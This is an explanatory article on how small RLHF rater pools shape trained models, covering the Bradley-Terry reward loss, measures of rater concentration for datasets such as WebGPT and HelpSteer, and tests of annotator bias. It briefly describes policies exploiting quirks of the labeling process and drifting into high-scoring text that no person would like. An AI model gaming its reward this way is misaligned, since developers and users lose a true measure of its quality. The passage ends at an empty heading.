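# Small annotator pools and the influence of individual raters on trained models

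## How raters' choices are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, but that alone makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at that early stage, which was prompted with the opening of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with text about governors, senators and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

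The judgements come from raters, the people developers pay or invite to compare model answers. Papers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. The raters behind one dataset form its rater pool, which is often only a few dozen people, and a handful of them can supply half the data. A model trained on that data may have learned the preferences of those few raters rather than those of people in general. Telling which it has learned requires some knowledge of how raters' choices change a model during training.

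*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that became standard. Raters first write example answers (demonstrations), and the developers train the language model to imitate them. Raters then compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. Finally, the developers train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

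RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Raters' choices now mainly affect style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Much of what developers have published about their raters dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns models long since replaced. The mathematics from those papers is still in use, but developers may well staff the rating work differently now.

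### From a choice on the screen to a score

Suppose a rater types a question about getting candle wax out of a tablecloth and sees two responses. Response A is two plain sentences, response B is a list of eight numbered steps, and the rater clicks on A. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an interface that worked roughly like this. The conversation continued from whichever response the rater picked.

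Raters can give more information than training uses. Anthropic's raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. Its raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They were invited to annotate the individual claims in each answer and to rate several qualities before giving a verdict on a five-point scale. Training used only the final verdict, with "much better" and "better" merged, which left three possible results: A, B or a tie.

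The reward model has to learn from these verdicts. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that puts out a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, a property that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, discuss at some length. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

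loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the two plain sentences (A) at 1.2 and the numbered list (B) at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if she chooses A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if she chooses B. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, which means raising the score of the chosen response and lowering the other. Her choice pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the other choice, which is 0.31 if she picks A and 0.69 if she picks B. The less expected choice therefore pushes more than twice as hard. Raters with unusual tastes will make more of these unexpected choices, at least early in training.

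The reward model uses the same weights to score the wax answer as it does to score every other response, so training that raises this score also slightly raises the scores of short, plain answers to other questions. This is how a reward model can give useful scores to responses that no rater has seen.

When Anthropic's researchers trained reward models on helpfulness comparisons alone, the formula's predicted probabilities closely matched how often raters actually made each choice. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. But the choices used in that check came from the same pool of raters as the training data. The researchers noted that the scores forecast what users will prefer, provided the crowdworkers represent those users well.

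### From scores to behaviour

The rater has now left the scene. In the next stage the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The usual algorithm in the early systems was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in any one step. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts and responses, is

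r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref is the same model before this stage began, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The second term is there because the reward model is only reliable for responses somewhat like those it learned from. Without a penalty the policy can wander off into text that scores well and that no person would like.

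The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds of this training for InstructGPT, using about 31,000 customer prompts. None of the prompts had human labels. Every judgement in this stage came from the reward model, so whatever it had learned from its raters affected all 256,000 rounds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, warned that this kind of training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. It added that testing the result on the same group of raters is perilous, since their approval shows only that the model has fitted their preferences.

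Developers can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses and keep the one to which the reward model gives the highest score. Nakano and colleagues found that this worked better than reinforcement learning in their setting. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

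In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) dropped the separate reward model. They scored each response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Developers put that score into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, so each choice raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

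### Choices, prompts and demonstrations

Raters supply more than choices. In many projects they also write prompts and demonstrations, and the three do different things to a model.

The model learns to reproduce a demonstration token by token, including the rater's phrasing and the length of the response. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives a rough estimate of less than one bit of information for a choice between two summaries and potentially thousands of bits for a written one. Prompts determine which subjects the reward model gets evidence about, although they contain no judgement. If half the prompts come from people who like to ask about cooking, much of that evidence will be about cooking.

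The share of prompts that raters write varies a lot between projects. Raters wrote 11,295 (89%) of the 12,725 training prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration stage, according to dataset sizes published by Ouyang and colleagues. (Some of these were variations that the researchers generated from a single rater's instruction.) Raters wrote 20% of the prompts for the reward model and none for the final stage, and OpenAI's customers supplied the rest. Anthropic skipped the demonstration stage, but its raters set the topics because they wrote the messages as well as judging the replies. WebGPT's raters had almost no influence on topics, because 98% of the comparisons concerned questions from a single Reddit forum.

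Anyone who wants to know how much a rater contributed should count each type of contribution separately. Someone who made a modest share of the choices may have written a large share of the demonstrations, and a total across the dataset would hide this difference.

### A loss with no term for the rater

Over a whole dataset, the reward model's loss is the average of the single-comparison losses:

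L = −(1/N) · Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ))

The index i runs over the N comparisons, and there is no index for raters, so shuffling the raters' names across the dataset would produce the same reward model. Every comparison counts equally, so a rater who supplies a tenth of the comparisons supplies a tenth of the terms in the sum. Anthropic's paper explicitly describes its comparisons as "binary and of equal weight".

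Liu and colleagues describe the standard model's assumption that every comparison follows the same probability law, whichever rater provides it, as if all raters shared one underlying scale of quality. When raters differ, the estimated scores can be biased, and the policy can be a poor fit for the people it is meant to serve.

Having several people rate the same pair would dilute any one person's influence, but developers seldom do this. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, on the comparisons where enough raters overlapped, taking the majority view of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison because it wanted as many comparisons as possible.

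InstructGPT's loss corrected for one kind of repetition. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 pairs from one person. When the researchers treated these pairs as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine responses weighed no more than a ranking of four. OpenAI also capped the prompts from any one customer at 200. Both measures are based on the idea that many data points from one source are less informative than the same number from different sources, but neither applies that idea to individual raters.

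### Why developers end up with few raters

Nobody sets out to train a model on a handful of people. Several ordinary decisions lead there.

Developers first screen the raters. OpenAI tested candidates for InstructGPT on whether they flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers, whether they ranked responses the same way, and how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers loosely applied cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project that trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, started with about 200 candidates and kept 70. Meta assessed raters for Llama 2 in several steps, covering reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found no figure for how many passed.

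Such tests select for taste as well as skill. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats InstructGPT's screening as a case of "extension", in which raters extend the designers' own judgement. There is only weak evidence that the raters who pass are much alike, which would make it matter less who labeled what. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hired without the test agreed about 77% of the time. It is also unclear whether strict selection improves the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not improve accuracy, although everyone in that data had already passed a first threshold.

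Each rater who passes then takes time to train and supervise. The summarization team gave its raters paid training, a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. It kept its good raters throughout the project and dismissed the weakest. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept their team small because this made it easier to communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. Their instructions also changed during the project, so each additional rater was one more person to keep up to date. This work grows with the number of raters, whereas another thousand comparisons from a trained rater cost only that rater's wages.

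Long tasks concentrate the work among fewer raters. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes and a demonstration about fifteen, and the raters usually had at least an undergraduate degree. At that rate, the roughly 21,500 comparisons and 6,200 demonstrations took about 5,100 hours. Few people who can do such work will give it hundreds of hours, and those few end up producing much of the dataset. Developers also save time by taking several judgements from one person on the same material, which adds labels without adding raters. In the book-summarization project, reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took 1.5, so the researchers typically asked for three comparisons per reading.

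Paying per task can also concentrate the work among a few raters, because a fast worker can keep taking tasks until none are left. Anthropic recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where payment is typically per task, and on Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange. The Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the total. The researchers further favored prolific workers by evaluating only the most prolific and choosing from that group whom to keep working with.

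The two platforms differ in more than pay, so this is only suggestive evidence about piecework. Hourly wages do not prevent concentration, since Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour and five raters still supplied around half of their data.

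## Counting who supplied the labels

Nakano and colleagues report that five of WebGPT's 56 raters supplied around half of its data. Most developers give only the size of the pool, which is less useful than each rater's share of the labels, because a pool whose members all do the same amount of work is very different from one in which a few do most of it. Anyone with a record of which rater supplied each label can calculate these shares in a few minutes.

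### From a record of labels to two numbers

The record needs a code for each rater that stays the same throughout the project, though it need not reveal who the person is. When a vendor recruits and manages the raters, the vendor holds the codes, so the developer should ask for them before the work starts. Someone who works through two vendors may still have two codes, and some of the work recorded under a code may not be the rater's own. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) warn that some of the volunteers who built the dataset through a website may have used automated techniques to enter data.

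The count should include only people whose labels the model trains on. OpenAI trained WebGPT's final reward models on about 16,000 of its comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. OpenAssistant has a larger gap between the data collected and the data recommended for training. Its 161,443 messages form 66,497 conversation trees (each a prompt and all the replies that branch from it), but 52,159 of these trees are a single prompt with no replies. Köpf and colleagues recommend training on the 10,968 completed trees for most purposes. Someone whose only contribution was an unanswered prompt counts as a contributor to the full dataset but has no influence on a model trained on the recommended version.

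Choices, prompts and demonstrations each need a separate count, in a unit that matches each label's weight in training. For InstructGPT, that unit is the ranking rather than the pairs derived from it, because the loss gave every ranking the same weight. If training uses the average of three raters' verdicts on a comparison, each rater should be counted as supplying a third of that label.

Suppose that rater i supplied nᵢ of the N labels of one type. Her share is pᵢ = nᵢ / N. With the shares of all R raters in order from the largest, two numbers describe the concentration of the data:

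top-5 share = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

effective number of raters = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_R²)

The sum of squares in the second formula is a probability. Pick a label at random, note who supplied it, put it back and pick again. The sum is the chance that the same rater supplied both. In a pool of 50 equal raters this happens one time in 50, and the effective number is 50. If one of the 50 supplies half the labels and the other 49 split the rest equally, it happens about one time in four, and the effective number falls to 3.9. (Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is.)

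Both numbers are worth calculating. The top-5 share is easy to explain, and it shows how much of the dataset would be in doubt if those five people had misread the instructions. But it is the same whether the five did equal amounts or one of them did nearly everything. The effective number is lower in the second case. Small contributors affect it less, because squaring a small share makes it tiny.

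### WebGPT's 56 contractors

OpenAI found 10 contractors through Upwork, who supplied around 25% of the data, and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, who supplied around 75%. Nakano and colleagues don't give individual shares, so the effective number of contractors has to be calculated from the two group totals.

The most even division possible is one in which the top five supplied 10% each and the other 51 supplied just under 1% each. The sum of squares is then

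5 × 0.10² + 51 × (0.50 / 51)² = 0.0500 + 0.0049 = 0.0549

and 1 / 0.0549 is about 18. Any less even division with the same top-5 share makes the sum larger and the effective number smaller. The examples below keep the other 51 contractors equal and vary only the top five.

| Shares of the top five contractors | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 18 |
| 20%, 12%, 8%, 6%, 4% | 14 |
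| 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 10 |
| 40%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% | 6 |

The last row is close to the worst case. The ten Upwork contractors averaged 2.5% each, so the busiest four of them supplied at least 10% in total. If the busiest contractor overall came from Surge AI, the other four in the top five also supplied at least 10% in total, which leaves at most 40% for the busiest. An Upwork contractor could not have supplied more than 25%. The effective number was between about 6 and 18, in a pool of 56.

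The figure also counts 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons together rather than separately, so it is unclear how many of each made up the top five's half. If OpenAI counted each as one item, the five supplied about 13,900 items. They could have written every demonstration and made 36% of the comparisons, or written none and made 64%. In the first case, they would have had the most influence on the model trained to imitate demonstrations, and in the second, on the reward model.

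OpenAI surveyed job satisfaction among all contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, which excluded people who left during the trial period or soon after. Three surveys produced 41 responses to each question, or about 14 per survey. This suggests that far fewer than 56 people were working at any one time, but the evidence is weak because some regular contractors may not have replied, and one survey covered demonstrations while two covered comparisons.

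### Pool sizes in other datasets

Several other projects have published enough to compare. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic paid people to provoke its models into harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describe two datasets that the chip maker NVIDIA released for training reward models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses the MultiPref dataset to test a way of learning how strongly raters prefer one response to another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with raters in five countries.

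In the table, "not disclosed" means that the developer's published account of its raters gives no figure.

| Dataset | Raters | Amount of data | Raters per item | How the work was divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 56 | 21,548 comparisons, 6,209 demonstrations | not disclosed | top 5 supplied about 50% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | usually 1 | not disclosed |
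| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | not disclosed | about 162,000 comparisons | 1 | about 20 supplied about 80% |
| Anthropic red teaming (2022) | 324 | 38,961 attacks | 1 | about 50 supplied about 80% |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | over 13,500 | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | several | a few heavy contributors; no percentage in the text |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | about 1,000 | 21,362 scored responses | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | not disclosed |
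| HelpSteer3 (2025) | over 6,400 | 40,476 comparisons | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | not disclosed |
| MultiPref (as used in 2025) | 227 | 10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts | 4 | can be computed from its rater codes |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | varies; at least 10 on some 2,600 items | median 26 conversations per rater, maximum 249 (PRISM, an earlier dataset: median 6) |

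The share of labels supplied by the busiest raters sets an upper limit on the effective number of raters, however many other people contributed. If k raters together supplied a share s, their squared shares add up to at least s²/k, so the effective number can be no more than k/s². For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, that limit is 20 / 0.8², or about 31. For the red-teaming data it is 78, less than a quarter of the 324 people who took part.

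The figure of 20 workers needs some care. It appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* where the researchers explain how they chose which Mechanical Turk workers to keep. They went on collecting data after that, partly from new Upwork recruits, and they note that the mix of workers changed over the project. The final dataset may therefore be somewhat more or less concentrated. (Mechanical Turk's share of the whole dataset, also about 80%, is a separate figure.)

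Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at provoking harmful responses and found large differences. They then repeated their main analysis, which compared how well different types of model resisted attack, correcting for both the most prolific workers and the unusually effective or ineffective ones. The main results did not change significantly. This supports the comparison between models, but it does not show what a reward model would learn from the same workers. Anthropic trained its harmlessness model only on attacks against one version of its largest model, which make up 17,739 of the 38,961, and the workers' shares of that subset could be different.

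A head count doesn't show how evenly the work was divided. OpenAssistant has by far the largest pool in the table, yet Köpf and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data, and they advise readers to bear this in mind when considering bias. The website awarded points for completed tasks and ranked contributors on leaderboards, which may have encouraged some people to contribute a lot.

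In the HelpSteer pools, the number of people hired may exceed the number whose labels remain in the final data. For HelpSteer2, the vendor removed annotations from raters it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Together, the vendor's and the researchers' filters discarded about half of all annotations. Both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 kept the three annotations on each item that agreed best. Raters with unusual views will lose more labels to this rule, so the final labels could be concentrated among fewer raters than the labels collected. It makes sense to calculate the effective number of raters before and after filtering, because a large drop would mean that the filter had reduced some raters' influence on the data as well as removing errors.

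A dataset with many raters overall can also have parts that only a few people labelled. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons with three judgements kept for each, or about 19 judgements per rater. But its multilingual part has only 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, and 2.1% of those, about 170, are in Indonesian. At three judgements each, that is roughly 500 judgements, which a few people could easily supply in two weeks. A developer who wants to know whose taste affects the Indonesian responses should count the raters for Indonesian separately.

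Raters who work for one vendor may also judge in similar ways. Scale AI managed the raters for HelpSteer3's general, science and coding tasks, and a company called Translated managed those for the multilingual tasks. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear verdicts, while Translated's more often called one response only slightly better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to judge more decisively. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses harder to tell apart. If the first explanation is right, a count of individual raters overstates the variety in the pool, and a second count by vendor would be useful.

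Community Alignment is the only dataset in the table whose published figures give a useful lower bound on the effective number, which is at least one divided by the largest single share. The busiest rater took part in 249 conversations. At the median rate of about 2.6 comparisons per conversation, that is roughly 640 comparisons, or 0.3% of the dataset, which gives a lower bound of about 360. The true figure is probably much higher, because the median rater made 67 comparisons and the mean is 65. A few very prolific raters would have pulled the mean well above the median. Even if five raters had matched the maximum, they would have supplied only about 1.4% of the data.

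### What developers disclose

The fullest accounts from 2025 and 2026 accompany datasets that companies have released for others to use. NVIDIA named HelpSteer3's two vendors and described the entry requirements for each group of raters and how it filtered their judgements, but it did not say how the work was divided. Meta, in a paper last revised in February 2026, gave the median and maximum number of labels per rater for Community Alignment. Those two figures fit on one line and are enough to rule out concentration like that in WebGPT.

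Companies have said much less about the data behind their own models. Wang, Dong and colleagues complained in 2024 that Meta had disclosed only that it used over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, it gave only a combined total of 10 million samples for demonstrations and preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, either directly or through vendors. These companies could have a large and balanced pool of annotators or a small group of experts who supply most of the labels in each field, and an outsider cannot tell which.

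Users of a dataset released without rater codes cannot calculate the top-5 share or the effective number, keep all of one person's labels on the same side of a train-test split, or test that person's influence by retraining without their labels. Simple averages also become hard to interpret. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a long and a short response. One rater supplied 400 of them and chose the long response 80% of the time. Six others supplied 100 each and chose it half the time. Overall, the long response won 62% of the time, which looks like a moderate preference for length. If each rater counts equally, the figure is 54%, and all of the difference from an even split comes from one person.

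*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages one of its measures over 44 cases in two ways, first weighting every case equally and then weighting every rater equally. The results differ by less than one point in each category, so prolific raters were not responsible for the pattern. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing which rater supplied each case.

Kaufmann and colleagues needed the codes in MultiPref for another purpose. They wanted to use a rater's speed as a sign of how strongly she preferred a response, on the theory that people decide faster when the choice is clear. Some people are simply quicker than others, so the researchers compared response times only within the work of a single rater. (In the event, response time proved a poor guide in this dataset, perhaps because raters also had to fill in categories and justifications.)

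Releasing participant codes need not expose anyone's identity. Anthropic's red-teaming release gives each participant an anonymous number from 0 to 318. That makes 319 numbers, but the paper reports 324 participants, a small discrepancy that nobody could have noticed without the codes. Of those participants, 115 completed a survey about their age, education and background. Because the data is anonymous, Anthropic cannot connect their answers to their attacks, so it cannot examine whether, for example, older workers attacked the models differently.

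Codes are also of limited use for comparing raters who never saw the same material. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, and the vendor rarely gave several of them the same set of items. Two raters in such a dataset might prefer long responses at different rates only because one of them saw better long responses. OpenAI avoided this problem in WebGPT by having every contractor complete the same 100 or so comparisons, which the researchers had also completed.

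## Testing whether a model recognises who wrote its training text

Relying on a few raters for most of a dataset does the most harm when the model learns those raters' habits that are unrelated to the task. Researchers call this annotator bias. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports four tests for it, which anyone can repeat if they know which rater produced each example.

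Suppose one rater tends to make the right answer the longest option, and another hides it among long wrong ones. A model that can tell their questions apart can answer many of them without knowing the subject. These patterns don't help it with a third person's questions, so its accuracy drops.

The researchers used three datasets for which crowdworkers wrote whole sentences. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the pair. For OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answers, based on a scientific fact. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking two concepts from a database of everyday knowledge. Every test used BERT-base, a small language model Google released in 2018, which was then close to the best available on all three datasets.

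### Adding the rater's identifier

The identifier test involves training the model twice, once on the original data and once with a code at the start of every example identifying the person who wrote it. In the second run, the examples in the development set, which is used to measure accuracy, also begin with these codes.

On OpenBookQA the codes raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, and on MNLI from 82.9% to 84.5%. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

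A gain from adding the writer's code means that knowing who wrote a question helps, and that the model had not fully inferred this from the wording. The lack of a gain is harder to interpret, because the writer may make no difference or the model may already recognise the writer without the code. The second explanation is plausible for CommonsenseQA, because its busiest raters were very easy to recognise.

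### Predicting the rater from the text

To test recognition, the researchers trained the model to predict the rater's code instead of the answer. The five raters with the most examples each had their own label, and everyone else shared a sixth, "other". The researchers scored the model on each rater using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model identifies most of that rater's examples and rarely labels other people's examples as that rater's.

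The top five CommonsenseQA raters scored between 0.76 and 0.91. OpenBookQA's busiest rater, who wrote 24% of the dataset, scored 0.80. On MNLI, every rater scored below 0.5. In general, the more a rater had written, the better the model recognised them.

Recognition alone is weak evidence of a problem. A rater who writes all her questions about volcanoes is easy to identify, but identifying her doesn't help a model answer them correctly. The test is still worth doing because it is easy, and a model that can't recognise a rater at all is unlikely to have learned much that applies only to her.

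### Testing on raters the model has not seen

In a rater-disjoint split, all of a person's examples go into either the training set or the test set. Geva and colleagues made ten of these splits for each dataset. Five each held out one of the busiest raters, and the other five each held out a group of five people who had written few examples. They compared each result with a random split of the same size, so a smaller training set could not explain a drop in performance.

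On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups. The largest drop amounts to roughly ten questions in a test set of about 44, but drops in all five groups are hard to attribute to chance. The CommonsenseQA groups were just as small, and their results were too noisy to support a conclusion, ranging from a 10-point drop to a 7-point rise with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points. On MNLI, changes ranged from a 5-point drop to a 3-point rise.

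Holding out one busy rater at a time gave mixed results on every dataset. Accuracy actually rose for eight of the fifteen raters.

### Telling bias from difficulty

Some raters write harder questions than others, so accuracy on a held-out rater's questions can fall even when the model has learned nothing about any particular rater. Easy questions raise accuracy, which can hide a real bias.

The augmentation test moves some of the held-out rater's examples into the training set. Geva and colleagues moved 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and removed the same number of other examples to keep the training set the same size. If her questions are simply hard, adding a few of them should make little difference, but if the model had been missing her habits, its accuracy on the rest should jump.

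Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the busiest raters on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA after the model trained on 10% of a rater's questions. For OpenBookQA's fifth-busiest rater, that is only about 36 questions. The two busiest CommonsenseQA raters best show why the test is necessary. Before the model had seen any of their work, it scored 4 and 8 points higher on their questions than on a random split, which looks like an absence of bias. Its accuracy still improved sharply once it had trained on a sample of their questions.

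A rater may reuse subjects as well as phrasing, so part of the improvement could come from learning about those subjects rather than recognising the rater. A developer can reduce this problem by moving only questions whose subjects don't come up again in the test set.

On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, even though 10% of the busiest rater's work is nearly 3,900 examples. The table shows the results and concentration for each dataset. The top-5 shares come from the sizes of the held-out sets, and the effective numbers are upper limits calculated from those shares.

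| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Raters | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Top-5 share | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Effective number of raters | at most 12 | at most 10 | at most 67 |
| Gain from identifier (points) | 4.2 | 1.7 (not significant) | 1.6 |
| Recognition of busiest raters (F1) | 0.80 for the busiest | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change on groups of unseen raters (points) | −23 to −12 | −10 to +7 | −5 to +3 |
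| Change after moving examples into training (points) | +10 to +20 | +10 to +20 | marginal |

Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI came out differently because its work was divided more evenly among raters and it had far more examples. The experiment can't show which mattered more, but someone could find out by cutting MNLI to 5,000 examples while keeping each rater's share the same. The model also got 83% of MNLI right to begin with, compared with just over half of the other two datasets, so shortcuts had less room to improve its score.

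### Later tests on other datasets

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, ran a similar test on TVQA, a set of 152,545 multiple-choice questions that 1,413 people wrote about television clips. They gave RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, the questions and answer choices but not the clips. It got 49% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and it could beat guessing only by using common sense or patterns in how people write questions.

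The researchers then trained the model on questions from nine of the ten busiest raters and tested it on questions from the tenth. In nine of the ten cases, accuracy was lower than on a split with all ten raters on both sides, by up to 21 points. But the size of the drop was a poor guide to the amount of bias. For the two raters with the largest drops, the model got about 30% right after training on the other nine, and 25% and 31% after training on the rater's own questions, so their questions were probably just hard to guess. Another rater's drop was under 2 points, yet the model got 65% right after training on her own questions and only 49% after training on the other nine raters' questions. The unseen-rater test alone would have missed how much the model could learn about her.

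For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write examples meant to fool a model, producing a dataset similar to MNLI. To check for annotator bias, they took part of the test set from writers whose work never appeared in the training set. Their figures suggest a modest bias, although they called the difference in accuracy on this part negligible. RoBERTa trained on three older datasets scored 32.8% on the whole test set and 33.7% on the part by unseen writers. When the researchers added the new training data, the scores were 53.7% and 49.7%. BERT showed the same pattern. Annotator bias would produce a gap like this, which appears only after a model trains on the other writers' work, but this gap is much smaller than the one on OpenBookQA.

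The problem nearly disappeared in a dataset that limited each person's contribution. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 workers and asked each to write no more than 32, or 2.6% of the total. They report replicating Geva and colleagues' result, but in six of their seven comparisons, average accuracy on questions from new workers was within a point of accuracy on a random split, and in the seventh it was two points higher. The choice of workers for the training set had a clearer effect. Accuracy was about three points lower when the model trained on questions from workers who spent little time or copied heavily from the passage than when it trained on questions from a random set of workers.

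### Models stronger than BERT

In most of these studies, different raters wrote about different material, so a model might have recognised raters by their subjects rather than their writing. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, avoided this by using two datasets in which the same four people judged every item and explained their judgements. One dataset used the same kind of task as MNLI, and in the other the raters judged how closely two sentences matched in meaning.

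On the MNLI-style dataset, a classifier could identify the writer of a single explanation only 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it received the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. For example, one person wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used the first person and words such as "might" more often.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to imitate each person separately, using hundreds of that person's explanations. They then showed groups of the models' outputs to a classifier trained on the human explanations. On the MNLI-style dataset, the classifier gave the intended person an average probability of 0.85 for one model and 0.91 for the other. Putting 50 of the person's explanations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning gave at best 0.49, although it worked almost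 as well as fine-tuning on the other dataset. The imitations were much harder to tell apart when the researchers trained one model on all four people's explanations, using a code to identify each person. Training on everyone together is closer to what developers do, so the separate models probably overstate how much of one person's style survives in an ordinary training run. The pool of four raters was also very small.

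The largest models can now recognise some writers without extra training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no list of candidates and no web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, though neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. BERT, by comparison, was trained on thousands of labelled examples and only had to choose between six labels.

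Most raters are much less exposed than those reviewers, and a rater who has published nothing and writes two-line prompts is at little risk of being identified. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was likely to have been in the model's training data. In a test on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right user in all five attempts for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of comments by users unfamiliar to it. It was also more accurate on longer texts, naming the writer of 43% of stories over 4,000 words and 14% of those under 500.

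Many of the specialists whom AI companies hire have published papers or written a lot online, so replacing their names with codes may not keep them anonymous if a developer releases long demonstrations they wrote. Raters who let an AI model do the writing are much harder to identify. The models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of published reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written. A dataset full of such text would have a different concentration problem, since many of the raters might be using the same assistant.

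A model that is better at recognising annotators does not necessarily have more annotator bias. A stronger model can learn subtler shortcuts, but it can also solve more of the task without them. None of these studies repeated the unseen-rater or augmentation test on a frontier model, so BERT's 23-point drop should not be used as an estimate for one.

### From written text to choices

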